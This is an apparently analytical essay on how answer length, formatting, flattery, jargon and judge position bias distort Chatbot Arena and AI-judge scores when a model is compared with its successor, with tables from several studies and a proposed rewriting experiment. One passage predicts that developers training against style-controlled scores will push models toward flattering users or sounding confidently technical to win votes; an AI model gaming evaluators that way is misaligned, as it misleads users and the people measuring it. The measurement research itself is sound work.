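Suppose a user asks how long two pumps take to fill a tank together if they take four and six hours alone. The old model replies "2.4 hours". The new model adds the two rates, shows the division and gets the same answer. Voters have good reason to prefer the new model's response because they can check it, and writing out the steps also tends to help a model get the answer right. But that response is also many times as long. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang list chain-of-thought explanations like this one among the limits of their method.

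Length is a mediator here, but the regression adjusts for length from working in the same way as length from padding. If answers that include working tend to win, they also raise the length coefficient, so the regression subtracts more from every model that writes long answers.

Whether this subtraction is an error depends on the question. The controlled gain estimates how voters would choose if both models wrote equally long answers, which is what a developer who suspects padding wants to know. Someone deciding whether to switch to the new model will get its explanations along with its answers, so for them the controlled gain leaves out part of the improvement.

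Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two roles of length. They treat the quality a judge sees in an answer as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with an entropy measure that does not increase when text is repeated.

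To test this, they gave GPT-4 Turbo different instructions for AlpacaEval's questions and had the same model judge the results against its standard answers. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Illogical, biased or toxic answers with about the usual amount of information also lost. When the instructions changed only the amount of detail, detailed answers beat standard ones and concise answers did worst. So this judge rewarded the extra content that usually comes with length, not length itself.

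Hu and colleagues then wrote a "Quality Enhancement" instruction that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. They also collected human votes and built a second test that compares each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word length band. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Instruction | People, usual reference | AI judge, usual reference | AI judge, length-controlled | People, reference of similar length | AI judge, reference of similar length |
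|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

People preferred the enhanced answers two times out of three, but AlpacaEval's length control erased that lead. Hu and colleagues count the whole 17-point difference as an error in the control, but some of it may come from people rewarding padding too. The fairer comparison is with references of similar length, where people still preferred the enhanced answers 58.9% of the time. On Arena's scale, this reduces the lead among human judges from 121 points to 62, so about half survives. With the AI judge, 37% of the lead survives when lengths match, and none survives the length-control regression.

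For the plain "detailed" instruction, the regression and the matched references give nearly the same result, so the regression doesn't always remove too much. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the matched references to a requested length, and if it padded a simple answer to 500 words, that reference would be easier to beat. Hu and colleagues list this as a limitation.

They also tested three successor pairs, the open TÜLU 2 models before and after preference training with DPO. Training made the answers 39% to 45% longer. The gains in points for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models were 154, 170 and 148 against the usual reference, and 82, 95 and 100 against references of similar length. By this method, 53% to 67% of the gain survives. However, the newer models were compared with longer references than their predecessors were, so the two scores behind each gain were measured against slightly different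 opponents.

An experiment with human judges also suggests that people do not reward length alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make answers longer while changing "nothing else", and paid participants chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time. On Arena, longer answers tend to win. If both results hold, much of Arena's length coefficient reflects what the extra text contains, and controlling for length removes real quality. But the participants had to justify each choice in writing, so they probably read more closely than a typical Arena visitor.

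### Presentation outside the four features

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length alongside four other features: list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each one they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrite the result again to take it out. They compared the two rewrites with each other and left the original aside, so that any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting appear on both sides. Three people judged every pair. (The appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, presumably a slip.)

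AI judges and people agreed most about structure. Reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. They disagreed much more about jargon and flattery, which Arena's regression does not measure. Reward models chose the version full of jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people split about evenly.

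Ignoring ties, a preference of 75% to 85% is worth about 190 to 300 points. A successor could gain at most that much on this AI-judged test by flattering the user in every answer when its predecessor never did. Controlling for length and markdown would remove almost none of that gain. With human voters, the gain from flattery may be small, which fits the modest effect of tone that Arena's researchers found when they added sentiment to the regression.

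This matters most once developers train against a controlled score. If longer answers and more bold type no longer raise the score, training will favour whatever else the judge likes, such as compliments or confident technical language. This is still a prediction, but the experimental Llama 4 Maverick kept an estimated 100 points of its lead over the released version after control for the four features.

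Adding features to the correction helps only with those features. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the rejected answer had the unwanted trait. The rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but by only 3 for length. It rose by 4 or 5 points for flattery and structure, within the margin of error.

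Confidence and grand claims are harder to count than bullet points. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both using summaries of 600 research ideas from two machine-learning conferences. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 15 versions of each. Some kept the idea but made the writing wordier, more visionary or more certain. Others removed the supporting substance, added a logical flaw or enriched the idea, and a few combined a weakened idea with impressive prose.

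When a sound version in plain language competed with a weak one in persuasive language, four general-purpose AI judges scored the sound one higher only 55.4% of the time, on average. Ties counted as failures, so random scoring would fall below 50%. Without Llama 3.1 8B, an old, small model, the average was 70%. Telling the judges to beware of style raised the average for all four by less than two points. Style changes alone altered 4.6% of the places in the top five ideas and 15.9% of those in the top 30.

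Ji and colleagues also asked people whether the style rewrites had kept the content. Overall, 93% of the rewrites had, but for the version with the most hype only 87.5% had. One in eight of those rewrites had therefore changed the idea as well as its presentation, so the judges may have been right to score some of them differently.

### Errors that voters do not notice

Even a perfect correction for style would leave a score that depends on what voters notice. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) deliberately varied correctness by having GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, combining six levels of factual or language error with two lengths. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. They then paired the answers to each question in every combination and in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. Crowd workers and two AI judges of the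 time judged all of them, and 20 experts, all with at least a master's degree, judged a sample of 200. Ratings start at 1,000 and use the same scale as Arena's.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 | 1,320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 | 1,052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 | 1,182 |
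| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1,025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes, about 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd workers rated long answers with about three major errors above short correct ones. One of those long answers included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day against stress. Halving the length lowered an answer's rating by 121 points among the crowd workers and 133 among the experts. The major errors lowered it by only 66 points among the crowd workers but by 270 among the experts. Each expert rating is based on only about 33 comparisons, so it could easily be off by 100 points, but the experts clearly penalized errors more than the crowd workers did.

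Style control could remove the 121 points for length. It could not raise the 66 points for major errors to 270, because it uses only the crowd's votes. A newer chatbot that makes fewer mistakes may therefore show almost no gain in either score. GPT-4 detected the errors far better than the crowd, but it rated correct answers with poor grammar below fluent answers with major errors. Wu and Aji got better results from GPT-4, especially on facts, by asking for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, but the same change did not significantly improve the crowd's judgements.

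### When length and quality cannot be told apart

In some data, the length coefficient can't be estimated at all. One example, mentioned in the first section, is an arena with only two models in which the new one always writes exactly twice as much as the old one. Suppose the new model wins 64% of battles, and call the constant length difference 1. The log-odds of a win, 0.58, must then equal the gap in strength plus the length coefficient, and any two numbers with that sum fit the data equally well.

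| Length coefficient | Controlled gap, in points | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 57 | 64% |
| 0.58 | 0 | 64% |
| 0.80 | −39 | 64% |

Every row fits the votes equally well, and more votes would not change that. At equal length, the new model could be much better, equally good, or worse.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that win rates can't separate strength from the effect of length if each competitor has its own strength and one fixed length, no matter how many competitors there are. Suppose θ is a competitor's strength, x is its length and c is the length coefficient shared by all competitors. For any number δ, replacing each θ with θ + δx and c with c − δ leaves every predicted win rate the same, because the added and subtracted δx terms cancel.

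They checked this on 48 sets of AI verdicts by fixing c at different values and refitting everything else. The log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits, changed by 0.0000 nats in every set. A change of about 2 nats would be enough for a conventional 95% margin. The largest sets gave no more information about c than the smallest, despite having 26 times as many comparisons.

Most methods still produce a length-corrected score when several fits are equally good, because they include a prior, an assumption that selects one of those fits. The prior that Xu and colleagues examine amounts to assuming that good answers are, on average, no longer than bad ones, which is the point in dispute when comparing a model with its successor.

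The assumption works on some data and fails on other data. In part of LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human labels, the worse answer looks more attractive by design. A correction for length and format, fitted using those labels, raised agreement with people from 58% to 86% on one such subset. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length without labels reduced the share of top summaries recovered from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction went from helping to hurting once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. Newer chatbots tend to be both better and wordier, so their correlation may well exceed that threshold, which could help explain why control did not bring the French ranking closer to capability benchmarks.

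Style bias also varies by judge. GPT-4o mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, though it marked down obvious filler. Several frontier judges picked the best answers every time without correction for style, but the samples were small.

Arena's votes are better than this worst case, because a model's length relative to its rival varies from one battle to the next. But that variation answers a narrower question than it seems to. For a single pair of models, suppose the true log-odds of a win are

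g + b × average length difference + w × (length difference in this battle − average length difference)

Here g is the gap at equal length, b is the effect of usually writing more, and w is the effect of writing more than usual in a particular battle. A regression with one length coefficient estimates w, since anything constant within the pair disappears into the strengths. Its controlled gap is therefore

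g + (b − w) × average length difference

which is right only if b and w are equal. They may not be. A model might write far more than usual when a question needs depth, and add the same cheerful offer of further help to every answer. Voters could value the first kind of length and ignore the second.

In the example from the first section, the average difference was 1.11 standard deviations and the coefficient was 0.249. The regression would subtract 48 points too many if habitual length had no effect on voters, and 48 too few if its effect were twice the coefficient. This effect, b, cannot be estimated from the votes, for the same reason as in the two-model arena.

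### Why control can enlarge a gap

The measured gain from one model to another is sometimes larger after style control than before, even when the two write alike. This may happen because adding a useful predictor to a logistic regression can widen all the estimated gaps between models, so the larger gain is not necessarily evidence of hidden quality.

Suppose model A beats model B 73% of the time when their styles are equal, which is a gap of 1 in log-odds. In half of their battles style favours A by 2 units of log-odds, and in the other half it favours B by the same amount. A then wins 95% of the first half and 27% of the second, or 61% overall, so the raw gap is 0.45, or 78 points. Adding style to the regression raises the gap to 1, or 174 points. The surviving share is therefore more than 200%, even though neither model had a style advantage on average and there was no confounding to remove.

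The cause is the curve of the sigmoid. Style alone decides many of the battles, and in those A's superiority changes few outcomes. The raw regression fits one flatter curve to all the battles together. Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out its size for AI judges that favour the answer shown first. Let D be the share of equally good pairs in which the judge picks the first answer minus the share in which it picks the second. If the regression leaves position out, gaps between models of similar quality shrink by a factor of about

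1 − D²

even if every pair appears in both orders. A judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so the fitted gaps are only 36% of their true size. In tests on new prompts, the shrinkage for 15 judges followed the formula closely.

The effect should be small on Arena. If a style advantage worth 0.249 in log-odds goes to each side half the time, the formula gives a shrinkage of 1.5%, so control would stretch a 100-point gap to between 101 and 102. The coefficients in RSI Arena imply a shrinkage of perhaps 4%, which is too little to explain the surviving shares of 108% and 109% there. Chance is a more likely cause. If an AI judge has a strong position bias, however, adding a position term could greatly enlarge a successor's gain even though neither model has changed.

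### Successors win more often than their scores predict

Converting a score gain into a win rate also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a 50-point gap gives the same win rate for any two chatbots. Choice theorists have doubted this assumption since the 1960s. People compare two nearly identical options on the few details that differ, so they may pick the better one more consistently than the gap in overall scores implies.

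Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They labelled every pair of models as versions of one model, sizes of one generation, other models from one company, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

log-odds of a win = k × (strength of A − strength of B)

with k set to 1 for unrelated pairs. Leaving out ties, they estimated k at 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for other models from one company. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles with Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. That is the difference between a lead of 105 points and one of 73. A smaller set of votes from 2025 points the same way.

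Related models also tie more often. Votes between versions end in a tie 44% of the time, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Counting ties as half-wins lowers the multiplier for versions to 1.19. Voters who differ in taste could produce the same pattern, and Bakshi and colleagues cannot rule that out.

If the same multiplier applies to raw and controlled scores, it doesn't change the share of a gain that survives control, but it does change what a gain in points means. Claude Opus 5.5's controlled lead over Opus 4.6 was at most 11 points in November 2026. Multiplying by 1.19 raises that to at most 13 points, or a win rate just under 52%, which is still not a large improvement.

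Pairs whose answers were more alike in wording and formatting had more decisive votes, which complicates style control. A difference in style may therefore both favour one answer and change how much the remaining difference in quality affects the vote. Arena's regression includes only the first effect.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

New votes on rewritten answers could solve most of these problems, which a better regression on the same votes cannot. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang wrote in 2024 that they hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown. In such a trial, researchers could rewrite the answers of a model and its successor to the same prompts, giving them a common length and format, and ask voters to choose again.

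| Battle | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Old answer against new answer, as written | The raw gain |
| Both rewritten to the old model's usual length and format | The gain without the new presentation |
| Both rewritten to the new model's usual length and format | The gain if the old model had the new presentation too |
| A short and a long version of the same answer | The effect of length alone |

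The last row gives direct evidence on the length coefficient, because both versions have the same content and the strengths cancel. When Xu and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of this kind and treated both versions as equal in quality, the fit depended on the coefficient. The usual design had given no information about it, but this one gave 11 nats with 8 pairs of versions and 173 nats with 40.

Every answer should go through the same rewriter, even if it is already the right length, so that both models' answers take on the same style. People who aren't voting on the answers should then check that each rewrite keeps the original's claims, steps, caveats and mistakes, since correcting errors would help the weaker model. If about 7% of rewrites fail, as in the study of research ideas, the experiment loses few answers.

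If nobody can shorten an answer without losing content, its length was a mediator. Dropping such answers would leave only those in which length mattered less, so researchers should report how many there are and collect votes on them separately.

The successor had a raw lead of 100 points, which the regression reduced to 52. If the lead stays near 100 at both common lengths, the regression removed real quality. If it falls to 20 and the checkers found no lost content, most of the gain came from style and length, and the regression removed too little. If the lead is large at the longer length and small at the shorter one, the new model probably makes better use of the extra space.

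Another set of rewrites could put both models' answers in the same neutral tone, to control for flattery and confidence. Some of the prompts should have known answers, because voters may miss errors even when the writing is plain.

Measuring a 100-point lead to within 10 points would take about 5,000 votes, not counting ties, for each kind of battle. Opus 5.5 collected about 16,000 votes on Arena in about two months, so a large site could collect enough for one successor pair. Measuring gains as small as those among recent Claude models to within 3 points would take around 50,000 votes for each kind.
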